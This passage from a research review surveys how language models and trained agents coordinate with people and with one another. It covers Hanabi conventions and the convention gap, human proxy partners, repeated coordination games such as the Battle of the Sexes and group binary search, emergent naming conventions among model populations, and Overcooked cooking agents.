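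Even with a better design, the task would not test focal points in Schelling's sense. His friends in San Antonio each looked for a place the others would also choose, whereas a lost hiker may not be thinking about the searchers at all. Hashimoto, Heintzman and colleagues (2022) assembled the 65 incidents and, in *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior*, simulated hikers using six kinds of movement to see which mixture best explained where searchers found them. In the best-fitting mixture, hikers kept going in one direction 56% of the time and followed trails, streams or other routes 38% of the time. They stayed put less than 1% of the time, but the researchers had excluded anyone found within a kilometre of the starting point, which probably removed many who had waited for help.

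A hiker who follows a stream may well end up at a lake. A model that predicts this has learned something about how people move, but not necessarily anything about what people expect of one another. Researchers could test whether it has learned those expectations by giving a person and the model the same map of real terrain and asking each to choose a place to meet the other.

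## Do models know and use the conventions of human Hanabi players?

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players coordinate through hints, and experienced players follow conventions that give a hint more meaning than its literal content. They publish these conventions online, so a language model may well have been trained on them. In two-player games with programs that imitate such players, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points out of 25, or 9.91 when its prompt included the conventions. A program trained without human games or text averaged 21.04.

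### How a hint can mean more than it says

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build one pile per colour in order from 1 to 5 and score a point for every card they add, so a perfect score is 25. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in another player's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and regains one with each discard. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it loses the third.

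Suppose the red pile shows a 1, and Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red. Bob can see no other red cards, so his card could be any of the nine that remain: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 can be played next. If Bob learned only the colour from Alice's hint, playing the card would fail with probability 7/9, or 78%.

Many players on the website hanab.live have learned the H-Group conventions, under which Bob would usually play the card at once. The meaning of a hint depends on whether it includes the card he would discard next, which is the oldest one that no hint has pointed out. If it does, the hint may be a warning to keep that card; otherwise, it means that one of the hinted cards is playable now or will be soon. When such a hint points out several cards for the first time, it refers to the one drawn most recently.

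Other codes would work too. Hu and Sadigh describe two equally reasonable ones: players can use colour hints for cards to play and number hints for cards to keep, or the reverse. Choosing between them is like choosing heads or tails when both players have to match, but in Hanabi a mismatch can lose the team one of its lives.

### How much people rely on conventions

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much people's success depends on more than the literal meaning of hints. For every card played, they calculated the probability that the play would fail, given only the literal meaning of the hints and the cards the player could see, as in Bob's case. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed.

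| Cards played by | Partner | Plays | Predicted to fail | Failed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People | AI | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI | AI | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

In human pairs, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card people played on the same turns, so they did not succeed by always choosing the safest card.

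The gap also depended on how the AI partner chose its hints. Two of the three programs that people played with, Full and Intentional, choose hints by predicting how the person will respond. The gap was 24.1 points with Full and 20.2 with Intentional, but 6.2 with Outer, which gives informative hints without making this prediction. People played cards of similar literal risk with all three programs, but 34.4% of their plays failed with Outer, compared with 14.4% with Full.

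Looking for extra meaning in a hint can backfire when the partner did not intend any. In human pairs, cards that no hint had pointed out failed 22.3% of the time, far less than the predicted 68.5%. With AI partners, such cards failed 84.3% of the time, more than the predicted 72.2%. People may have been reading signals into hints that the AI had chosen for other reasons.

A positive gap does not prove that players share a convention, because a partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards also produces one. The near-zero gap between AIs is also less informative than it looks, because they took no literal risk on 82% of their plays, where the gap could only be zero. The human pairs came from a website whose community teaches conventions, so casual players probably rely on them less.

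Fukushima and colleagues did not test any language models. The programs in the table follow hand-written rules, except for Full and Intentional, which use a fixed procedure for reasoning about intentions. The results therefore show what a good partner for experienced players needs to handle, but not whether a language model can.

### Conventions that emerge without human data

Some of these conventions can arise without human examples. Off-Belief Learning, which Hu and others introduced in 2021, trains agents by reinforcement learning without human games. A level 1 agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns little from a hint beyond the hint's literal content. A level 2 agent interprets them as the moves of a level 1 agent, and so on. These levels resemble those in cognitive hierarchy theory, except that the lowest-level agent interprets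 hints literally.

Fukushima and colleagues found that the convention gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4 at level 2 and 21.7 at level 5. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) traced most of this rise to one rule, which is to play a card when your partner tells you its colour. At level 5, 40% of all plays followed such a hint immediately. The literal calculation predicted that 41.1% of these plays would fail, but only 0.8% did, a gap of 40.3 points. The gap for people was almost the same, at 40.9 points.

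These agents therefore reached a convention that people also use, without any human examples. This is probably because even a partner who expects its hints to be read literally gains more from describing cards that will soon be useful. An agent one level up can then learn that the cards its partner describes tend to be playable. A language model's use of the same convention would therefore be weak evidence that it had learned the convention from human text.

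The finesse, a more elaborate convention, is a better test. Suppose the red pile shows a 1, and Alice tells Cara that a certain card in her hand is red. Bob, who plays before Cara, can see that the card is a red 3, which can't be played yet. He concludes that Alice must be relying on him to have the red 2. By convention, it should be the newest of his cards that no hint has pointed out, so he plays it.

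In two-player games, the hinted card and the card to play are both in the partner's hand. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person received a colour hint about one card and immediately played a different card that no hint had pointed out. The literal calculation predicted that 69.6% of these plays would fail, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 agents rarely made such plays and gained little from their partner's hint when they did. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that Off-Belief Learning may be unable to represent such hints because it builds a hint's meaning from what a fixed earlier agent would have done.

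Human text could be especially useful here because the written conventions explain the finesse in a few sentences. Researchers could test whether a language model benefits by measuring its convention gap on these plays with a partner who uses the finesse.

### Programs that stand in for human players

Testing every new agent with people is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025) built human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human play and used in place of human partners. They trained the proxies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all by players who followed the H-Group conventions.

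They first trained imitators to predict a player's next move. The imitators were fragile, probably because a small mistake could lead to a situation that rarely occurred in the records. When playing with copies of themselves, they lost all three lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games and in 66% to 76% of three-player games.

To make the imitators more reliable, Dizdarević and colleagues continued training them in self-play, but penalised them for moving away from the original imitator. Training minimised

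(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × distance from the imitator,

where the distance compares the probabilities that the two programs give to each move. With λ between 0.1 and 0.3, the resulting proxies lost fewer than 0.4% of games with their copies.

The penalty was needed to preserve the human conventions the agent started with. In a separate experiment, an imitator correctly predicted 67% of human moves before further training. After self-play that rewarded only the score, without the penalty, it predicted only 33%. The resulting agent played well with copies of itself but coordinated poorly with the original imitator.

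Dizdarević and colleagues found that the proxies predicted 63% of human moves in two-player games and about 44% in three-player games, compared with 67% and 51% for the imitators. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did. In one game that the researchers examined move by move, the proxies followed the conventions 88% of the time. But no people played with the proxies, which the researchers acknowledge would be the ultimate test.

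The proxies may also miss rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained simple imitators on 1,700 of the games the challenge released. The imitators learned to play a card after a colour hint but not to use the finesse. For playing a card after a colour hint about a different card, their gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. The challenge's two-player proxies learned from about 60 times as many games and received further training, so they may use the finesse, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them.

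### How DeepSeek-R1 did with the proxies

The challenge gives outside researchers 3,079 human games to learn from and keeps the proxies on a server so that researchers can't tune their agents to them. A team that loses all three lives scores zero. The table gives each agent's mean score with the proxies, followed by its median.

| Agent | How it learned to play | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
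| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | reinforcement learning, no human data | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Best reply to an imitator | practice with an imitator of the public games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | practice with many self-play agents | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | self-play with renamed colours | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Regularised self-play | self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
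| Ordinary self-play | practice with its own copies | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | general training, plus conventions in the prompt | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general training | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Imitator | copying the public games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |

Two proxies playing together averaged 22.76, so the Off-Belief Learning agent did nearly as well with them as they did with each other. It probably helped that the agent had arrived at the same convention for colour hints. Its difficulty with the finesse may not have lowered its score much, since such plays are uncommon and the proxies may not use them reliably either.

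DeepSeek-R1's median of zero means it lost all three lives in at least half of its two-player games. With the conventions in its prompt, its other games must have averaged at least about 20 points to bring the mean up to 9.91. So the model usually either scored zero or did about as well as the Off-Belief Learning agent. A few misread hints may explain much of its low score, since three mistakes are enough to reduce a good score to zero.

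Giving DeepSeek-R1 the written conventions raised its two-player score by about 4.5 points. Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games with the model, compared with 1,000 for the other agents, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The model therefore either did not know the conventions well beforehand or did not use them without a reminder. Even with the reminder, it did no better than an agent trained only by playing with copies of itself.

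In three-player games, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score of any agent tested, with or without the conventions. But its lead over regularised self-play was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance over 100 games. Dizdarević and colleagues did not include the Off-Belief Learning agent because they had no three-player version of it. The written conventions made almost no difference, raising the score by 0.24 points.

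It is unclear why the model did so much better with three players. One possible reason is that the tested agent sometimes controls two of the three seats, so part of its score depends on how well it coordinates with itself. This applies to all the agents in the table, but it could help some more than others.

The prompt may have made the model play worse. The version that Dizdarević and colleagues published gives the team three hint tokens and eight lives, the reverse of the real game, although it also states that losing three lives ends the game. It tells the model to play a card only if it is certain the card will fit, which may discourage moves that rely on a partner's intentions. It also shows only each teammate's latest move, so the model can see what earlier hints revealed but not when or in what situation teammates gave them.

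The results for the other agents again show that an agent that resembles people more closely does not necessarily coordinate better with them. The imitator correctly predicted 46% of human moves but averaged 2.12 points with the two-player proxies, while the agent trained as a best reply to an imitator predicted 25% but averaged 19.41 points.

The challenge also has an optional second part, predicting human moves. Dizdarević and colleagues left testing DeepSeek-R1 on it for future work. The model's predictions would help show whether it lost games because it misunderstood how the conventions apply to a particular hand or because it failed to act on them.

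### Models playing with one another

DeepSeek-R1 is now nearly two years old, but most Hanabi tests of other language models have paired them with models instead of human proxies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar et al., 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games per team size. The best models, which included o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score about 18 to 23.

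DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games with a copy of itself. This score is not comparable to its 5.43 in the challenge, because the partner and prompt were different and Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all three lives. A team that plays 14 cards correctly and then loses its last life scores 14 under their rule and zero in the challenge.

The scoring rule alone can make a large difference. Fukushima and colleagues scored the same human–AI games under two rules. The average was 12.1 points if teams kept their points after losing and 7.2 if they did not.

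Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams, in which one copy of Grok-3-mini played with copies of o4-mini. The mixed teams' average score fell between those of the all-Grok-3-mini teams (14.9 points) and the all-o4-mini teams (11.3). Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that scores change smoothly as stronger models join a team, without the sharp drop that is common when self-play agents play with unfamiliar partners.

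One would expect a smooth change if both models had learned the same conventions from human text, but it could also occur if they used few conventions and mostly took hints literally. Level 1 Off-Belief Learning agents have almost the same small convention gap with their own copies (1.6 points) as with independently trained agents (1.2 points), because they have few private conventions. Researchers could help separate these explanations by calculating the language models' convention gap from the 1,520 games that Ramesh and colleagues have published.

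### Why knowing the rule may not be enough

To apply a convention, a player has to keep track of the game. For example, to tell whether a hint is a warning, Bob has to know which of his cards is the oldest one that no hint has pointed out. Ramesh and colleagues tested this skill by giving models either a prompt that listed what each card could still be or one that required them to keep their own notes from turn to turn. On average, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower when it kept its own notes, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower.

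Advice about strategy did not help every model either. A prompt that added general Hanabi strategies, a list of possible cards and instructions to calculate probabilities raised the scores of Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 2.7 points on average compared with a minimal prompt. But it lowered the scores of all but one of the models that do not reason at length before answering. This shows that a model can play worse after receiving useful information about a game, though not that the strategies themselves did harm, because the prompt changed several things at once.

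A player also needs to know whether its partner follows the same convention. Hayler and colleagues tested recent language models on a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Most failures happened because the players made different assumptions about which conventions they shared. Often, the player receiving a hint assumed that its partner was following the Good Touch Principle when it wasn't. Under this human convention, players hint only at cards that the team will eventually play.

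In these games, the team lost because the receiver knew a human convention and acted on it. Assuming that the partner followed the convention would have been reasonable with a player from hanab.live. As in the game with the cat, the dog and the light, the models treated a possible convention as one they already shared.

Hayler and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by telling both models to avoid arbitrary conventions. Across nine coordination games, this reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It's good advice for strangers with nothing in common, but it could make a model a worse partner for experienced Hanabi players, who expect it to use their conventions. A model that works with both kinds of partner needs a way to tell which it has.

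### Agreeing on a convention in words

The simplest way to find out is for someone to say which convention to use. Hu and Sadigh built instructRL, the 2023 method they also used in the game with five balls, around this idea. In Hanabi, it works as follows:

1. A person writes an instruction, such as to play the cards whose colour the partner has just named.
2. A simple program describes the partner's last move and each possible reply in words.
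3. A language model, in this case a version of GPT-3.5, answers whether the agent should make each reply, given the instruction. A reply scores 1 if "yes" is more likely than "no", and 0 otherwise.
4. The method turns these scores into a probability for each reply, with higher probabilities for those that the language model approved.
5. An agent then learns the game by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for replies that have a high probability.

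During training, the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + λ log *p*(*a*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the score it expects to earn after the action, *p*(*a*) is the probability from step 4, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. If two actions lead to about the same expected score, the instruction decides between them. If one is much better for the team, the agent can still choose it against the instruction.

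This division of labour suited the models of the time. GPT-3.5 received only the partner's last move, not the rules of the game, and could not have played Hanabi well by itself. The skill came from reinforcement learning, which started from a level 1 Off-Belief Learning agent. The language model only had to steer training towards one of several equally good conventions, and Hu and Sadigh gradually changed the strength of its influence during training.

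The method produced two different agents, one that mainly used colour hints to mark playable cards and another that mainly used number hints. Playing with copies of themselves, they averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points, only slightly below the 23.96 of an agent trained without an instruction. Agents trained separately with the same instruction also played well together.

Ten people then each played one game with each of three agents: the one trained without an instruction, an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. As before, a game scored zero if the players lost all three lives.

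| Agent | Mean score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, but the person had not read the instruction | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, and the person had read the instruction | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The difference is large, although it comes from a small sample. Training an agent to follow a convention that people can describe in words did not by itself make it a better partner. People coordinated well with it only once they knew which convention it was using. The improvement came from people adapting to the agent, which had already finished training.

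Reading written conventions raised people's average score by nearly 11 points and DeepSeek-R1's by only 4.5, but this doesn't establish that people are much better at applying them. The people had to learn one short rule that their partner had been trained to follow, while DeepSeek-R1 received several pages of conventions covering discards, warnings and the finesse. A fairer comparison would give a current language model the same short instruction and the same partner that Hu and Sadigh's participants had.

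Later researchers have tried other ways to combine language or human conventions with trained skill. In 2025 work cited by Fukushima and colleagues, Bredell and colleagues added human-style conventions to the actions an agent can choose from, so that it does not have to discover them itself. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on records of stronger models' games. After this training, it reliably hinted at 1s early in the game and then played them, which it had rarely done before. A second version, trained by reinforcement learning on ratings of individual moves, scored 7.5 points higher than the original model. These gains came from examples and feedback on actual positions, which a written list of conventions does not provide.

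## Can models and people fall into step over repeated play?

A wrong first guess matters little if two partners can correct it on the next try. Language models have often been poor at this. Some worked out what a partner was doing but did not act on it, and others kept changing their answers when they should have stuck with one. In an experiment with 195 people, GPT-4 coordinated better with its human partners when it was prompted to predict their next move before choosing its own. A much newer model, GPT-6.1, succeeded 89% of the time in a shared-kitchen task when its partner, another program, could follow its lead, but only 33% of the time when it had to find out what the partner could cook.

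### One player has to give way

Suppose two players are trying to name the same side of a coin, and in the first round one says heads and the other says tails. They will match in the second round only if exactly one of them changes. If the first player changes with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*, the chance that they match is

*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*).

If two players give different answers and each always switches to the other's last answer, they will keep swapping and never match, like people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. They also won't match if both always repeat their own answers. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, they match half the time. They are sure to match only if one switches and the other doesn't, so they need different roles even though they want the same answer.

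After a mismatch, a model should therefore switch its answer if its partner will probably repeat theirs, and otherwise keep its own. Knowing that most people say heads isn't enough to predict what the partner will do. The model also needs some idea of how people react to a mismatch, or it has to learn this from its partner's moves.

### GPT-4 did not take turns

In the game economists call the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Each cell gives Player 1's points, then Player 2's.

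| | Player 2: football | Player 2: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns. Over ten rounds, each player then earns 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 points.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models play ten rounds with one another and with simple programs. They called the options J and F so that the models would not respond to familiar names. One program started with the option GPT-4 preferred and switched every round, whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every round, so it matched the program in only five rounds and earned 50 of a possible 85 points.

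GPT-4 did the same when Akata and colleagues changed the names and order of the options, the units of payment or the cover story. Yet when they asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and when it only observed two other players, it was right from round 3. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting moves and acting on the predictions in rock-paper-scissors.

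Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. As Player 1, GPT-4 began taking turns in round 5 and matched the program in eight of the ten rounds, for 71 points. The prompt didn't help when GPT-4 was Player 2; it matched the program in five rounds without the prompt and three with it. Ten rounds per position is a small sample, but the Player 2 result is a reason not to assume that the prompt helps in general.

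The test also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because Akata and colleagues allowed only a one-token answer, roughly a single short word. Without the extra prompt, GPT-4 could not reason in writing before it chose, which current models usually can do.

### GPT-4 with human partners

Akata and colleagues next recruited 195 people through Prolific. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They randomly assigned each person to play with ordinary GPT-4 or GPT-4 with the predict-first prompt. They told participants that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, though everyone played with GPT-4. Players could see past choices but could not talk, and each point added to their pay.

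In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored more when GPT-4 was prompted to predict their choice before making its own (standardised regression effect 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). The two players also chose the same option more often (effect 0.33, interval 0.15 to 0.51). The prompt thus helped with human partners, who could respond to GPT-4, as well as with a program that followed a fixed pattern. Across the two games, it also made participants more likely to think they had been playing with a person.

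The experiment does not show how GPT-4 compares with a human partner, because no participants played with each other. It also can't separate GPT-4's adaptation from people's, because a person can easily coordinate with a partner that always insists on its own option by giving in. Someone who gave in for all ten rounds would earn 70 points to GPT-4's 100.

The prompt made no clear difference to people's scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In earlier tests of that game, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a program that betrayed it in the first round and then cooperated in every later round. This was not necessarily a bad choice, because refusing to cooperate can be the best strategy when both players know which round is the last. But GPT-4 did start cooperating again when its prompt included a sentence about other players sometimes making mistakes.

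The other models in these experiments were Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two OpenAI models older than GPT-4. Researchers have since tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in a repeated number game, and have tested GPT-6.1 in a shared-kitchen task.

### When everyone changes at once

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares groups of models with groups of people in a number game called Group Binary Search. Each player picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target between 51 and 100. After each round, all players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much. They cannot talk or see one another's numbers, and the game ends after 15 rounds.

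For example, suppose two players face a target of 70 and both start with 25. Both learn that their total of 50 is 20 too low. If each adds 20, the total rises to 90, which is 20 too high. If each then subtracts 20, they are back at 50. They would have hit the target at once if each had added 10, or if one had added 20 and the other had stayed at 25.

The human results come from an experiment published in 2011, with 18 groups of two to 17 people. Maini and colleagues gave groups of models the same targets and group sizes. People and models never played together. The table shows the average number of rounds each kind of group needed, with the models allowed to reason in writing first. Unsolved games count as 15 rounds. Small groups had two or three players, medium groups four to seven, and large groups 10 to 17.

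| | Small: direction only | Small: exact error | Medium: direction only | Medium: exact error | Large: direction only | Large: exact error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.29 | 4.34 | 10.84 | 8.72 | 12.85 | 11.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.72 | 5.37 | 7.60 | 8.08 | 13.65 | 12.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.65 | 5.02 | 10.48 | 8.40 | 12.60 | 12.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.09 | 8.98 | 11.60 | 13.68 | 14.60 | 15.00 |
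| Llama 3.3 | 7.21 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 14.64 | 14.10 | 14.75 |

In small groups that learned only the direction of the error, all four models needed fewer rounds than people. Learning the exact error more than halved the number of rounds people needed in small groups, but it saved the two DeepSeek models less than two rounds and made Gemini and Llama slower.

One reason is that the models overreacted. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error in the next round, while groups of models corrected about 139%. If the total was 20 too low, people would typically raise it by about 15, leaving it about 5 short, while models would raise it by about 28, overshooting by about 8.

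Small errors are a particular problem because players can't split an error of 1, so one player has to change by 1 while the others don't change. Copies of a model that receive the same feedback tend to react alike, as they did when Ballestero and colleagues asked them to name different things. This may explain why DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, failed in 30% of the small-group games with exact feedback. In those games it finished only 1.2 away from the target on average.

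Small groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, Gemini and Llama solved only 14% of the games with exact feedback, a smaller share than groups made up of any one of these models. Even with different models in a group, the players did not divide up the work.

People did divide up the adjusting, at least in part. As human groups approached the target, fewer players changed their numbers. In games with exact feedback, 4% of players in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large groups kept the same number throughout. No model did this in any game. Because these people never changed their numbers, the other players had fewer moves to anticipate.

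Human groups also improved with practice. With each new game of the same type, they needed about 0.9 fewer rounds when they knew only the direction of their error and 0.6 fewer when they knew the exact error. The models could see the results of all earlier games in the session, but most showed no clear improvement. Gemini became slower in games with exact feedback when it reasoned in writing.

Maini and colleagues tried telling the models to develop a consistent role and to react less if others seemed to be reacting too much, but most of the models then took longer to solve the games. Training had a stronger effect. The researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason for doing so, and over the course of training it went from changing its number almost every round to hardly ever changing it. Groups often solved the most games with versions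 between these extremes, as one would expect if some players need to change their numbers while others keep theirs. According to Indiana University's summary of the project, the researchers are now designing training that rewards complementary roles.

These results do not show how a mixed group of models and people would do. Maini and colleagues suggest that the models' overreaction might complement human caution. In the example above, a model that corrects the whole error would succeed immediately if the person made no change. If the person also corrected half the error, the total would overshoot by 10.

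### Conventions among models

Groups of models can settle on a convention guided only by success and failure. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed this with a naming game played by 24 copies of a model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each named one of ten letters. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see the results of its last five interactions, but the prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

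With each of the four models tested, every copy eventually gave the same letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds of play across the group, and Llama 2 took longer. When the copies could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on "A", which most of them named from the start. Most people also chose "A" when trying to match in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment.

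Other conventions depended less on the models' first choices. With "A" removed from the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no clear favourite in its first interaction, yet groups of its copies settled on some letters more often than others. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and trace it to how models respond to their history. In one test with the letters M and Q, a model chose M 85% of the time after a certain pattern of results. When the researchers swapped the two letters in that pattern, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Such small differences build up as the copies interact, so testing a model once may not reveal which convention its copies will reach.

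In the same test, the copies nearly always repeated a letter that had just worked (99.4% of the time) and dropped one that had just failed (97.3%). This works in a large group because each copy usually meets a new partner, but it would work badly for two copies that kept meeting each other. At those rates, both would usually switch letters after an initial mismatch, and the formula above gives them only about a 5% chance of matching on the second try. A person could avoid this problem by sticking to one letter, because the model would soon switch to it.

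*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated much larger groups, using choice probabilities extracted from GPT-4o and three other models in earlier work. The agents chose between two words, and some met only a few fixed neighbours. For 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the agents reached agreement in every run, whatever the network. Passaro and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, people agreed on a name when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each person had only four neighbours. The comparison between the simulations and that experiment is loose, since the simulations could run for up to 100,000 rounds.

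Which word won could also depend on which agents met. With 10,000 agents using GPT-4o's probabilities, "she" always beat "he" when every agent could meet every other, but "he" won 95% of the time when each had four fixed neighbours. A person joining such a group could not predict its convention from the model's answers alone and would have to learn it by playing.

These naming games involved only models and allowed no conversation. Reference games are closer to how people build conventions by talking. In these games, one player repeatedly describes unfamiliar shapes so that the other can pick them out, and human pairs usually shorten their descriptions as they settle on names. Pairing a person with a model would test whether they can do this too, and whether each still understands the other as the descriptions get shorter.

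### Why self-play cooks fail with strangers

The soup-making game Overcooked requires the same kind of adjustment during a longer task. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did poorly in it with live human partners. Players need a convention more in some kitchens than in others. In the layout called coordination ring, the cooks move around a narrow loop and block each other unless they go in compatible directions. In forced coordination, one cook can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pots, so they have to pass things across a counter.

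*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' conventions carry over to new partners in a version of the game with three recipes. All three earn the same reward, but each needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, so both agents have to choose the same recipe. Agents that had trained together completed a dish every time, but only 19% of the time when paired with agents from other training runs. Some of these new pairs failed even though both agents had learned the same recipe, so they must have relied on other habits that their new partners did not share.

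### Language models in the kitchen

A language model starts without the private habits that agents develop in self-play, and it can read a description of the task. ProAgent, a 2024 system, uses a language model to guess its partner's intentions and choose its own next job, such as picking up an onion. Ordinary code then finds the route and carries out the movements.

In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared ProAgent and their own method, Co-π-tree, with agents trained by reinforcement learning, including COLE, which trains with a growing range of partners. The table gives average team rewards over both starting positions. All the partners were programs that the agents had not trained with, and the agents did not talk with them. One was a human proxy, but the paper does not give separate scores for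 it.

| Agent | Cramped room | Coordination ring | Counter circuit | Asymmetric advantages | Forced coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 156.3 | 115.7 | 33.2 | 170.7 | 20.7 |
| COLE | 153.8 | 147.2 | 85.7 | 168.8 | 40.7 |
| ProAgent | 169.7 | 147.2 | 107.2 | 242.5 | 45.0 |
| Co-π-tree | 181.2 | 164.0 | 116.9 | 256.9 | 49.2 |

ProAgent did better than the self-play agent in every kitchen and scored more than three times as much in counter circuit, a large loop with narrow passages. This is good evidence that language models can work with unfamiliar programs, but weaker evidence that they can predict what people expect, because much of the advantage may come from knowledge of the task and from the code that handles movement. When Biswas and colleagues let language models control each step directly, the models often failed at jobs that one cook could do alone.

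Smaller models can struggle even to choose a job. *CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) found that open models with up to 70 billion parameters often chose impossible actions when playing the cooking game Overcooked with another program, such as trying to put an onion in a pot before picking one up. A low score in Overcooked may therefore come from such errors rather than from a failure to form conventions.

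### Rules written by a model, tested with people

Zhang and colleagues also ran tests with human partners but left out ProAgent because it queries a language model before each decision, which made it too slow for people to play with. Co-π-tree avoids this delay by using a language model only beforehand. GPT-4o writes one set of rules for predicting what the partner will do and another for choosing the agent's own job. The program tries the rules with a partner, and GPT-4o revises the ones that caused problems. After ten rounds, the result is ordinary code that runs without a language model.

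Twenty volunteers played with the finished agents through a website, without chat. Nearly all were new to Overcooked, and each had at least five practice rounds. Co-π-tree had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

A comparison between versions of Co-π-tree suggests that its predictions helped more with human partners than with programs. In one version, GPT-4o wrote rules for predicting the partner, but the agent did not use the predictions when it chose a job. The full version earned more on average than this one in all five kitchens when the partner was a live person, but less in three of the five when the partner was a program. Zhang and colleagues suggest that relying on predictions is less useful when the partner's actions are hard to interpret.

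One would expect this result if GPT-4o had learned from human text how people behave. But many of its predictions follow from the task itself, for example that a cook holding an onion will put it in a pot. People who are trying to do well may follow the logic of the task more closely than some trained agents do.

The agent still used some conventions. In forced coordination, it earned 62.7 in one position and 35.6 in the other. Zhang and colleagues think that rules revised with one partner can fit that partner's habits, such as when the partner leaves a dish on the counter, and then work less well with someone whose habits differ.

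Talking would make such differences easier to resolve. Zhang and colleagues mention another language-model cooking agent that takes conversational instructions from people through a chat window. They left it out of their comparison because the chat would have given it information the other agents lacked.

### Knowing when to drop a plan

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a language-model agent correctly identifies its partner's current job but selects or continues a job that doesn't complement it. The paper counts such a decision as part of the belief–action gap. For example, a cook can know what her partner is doing and still get in the way by finishing a job that is no longer useful.

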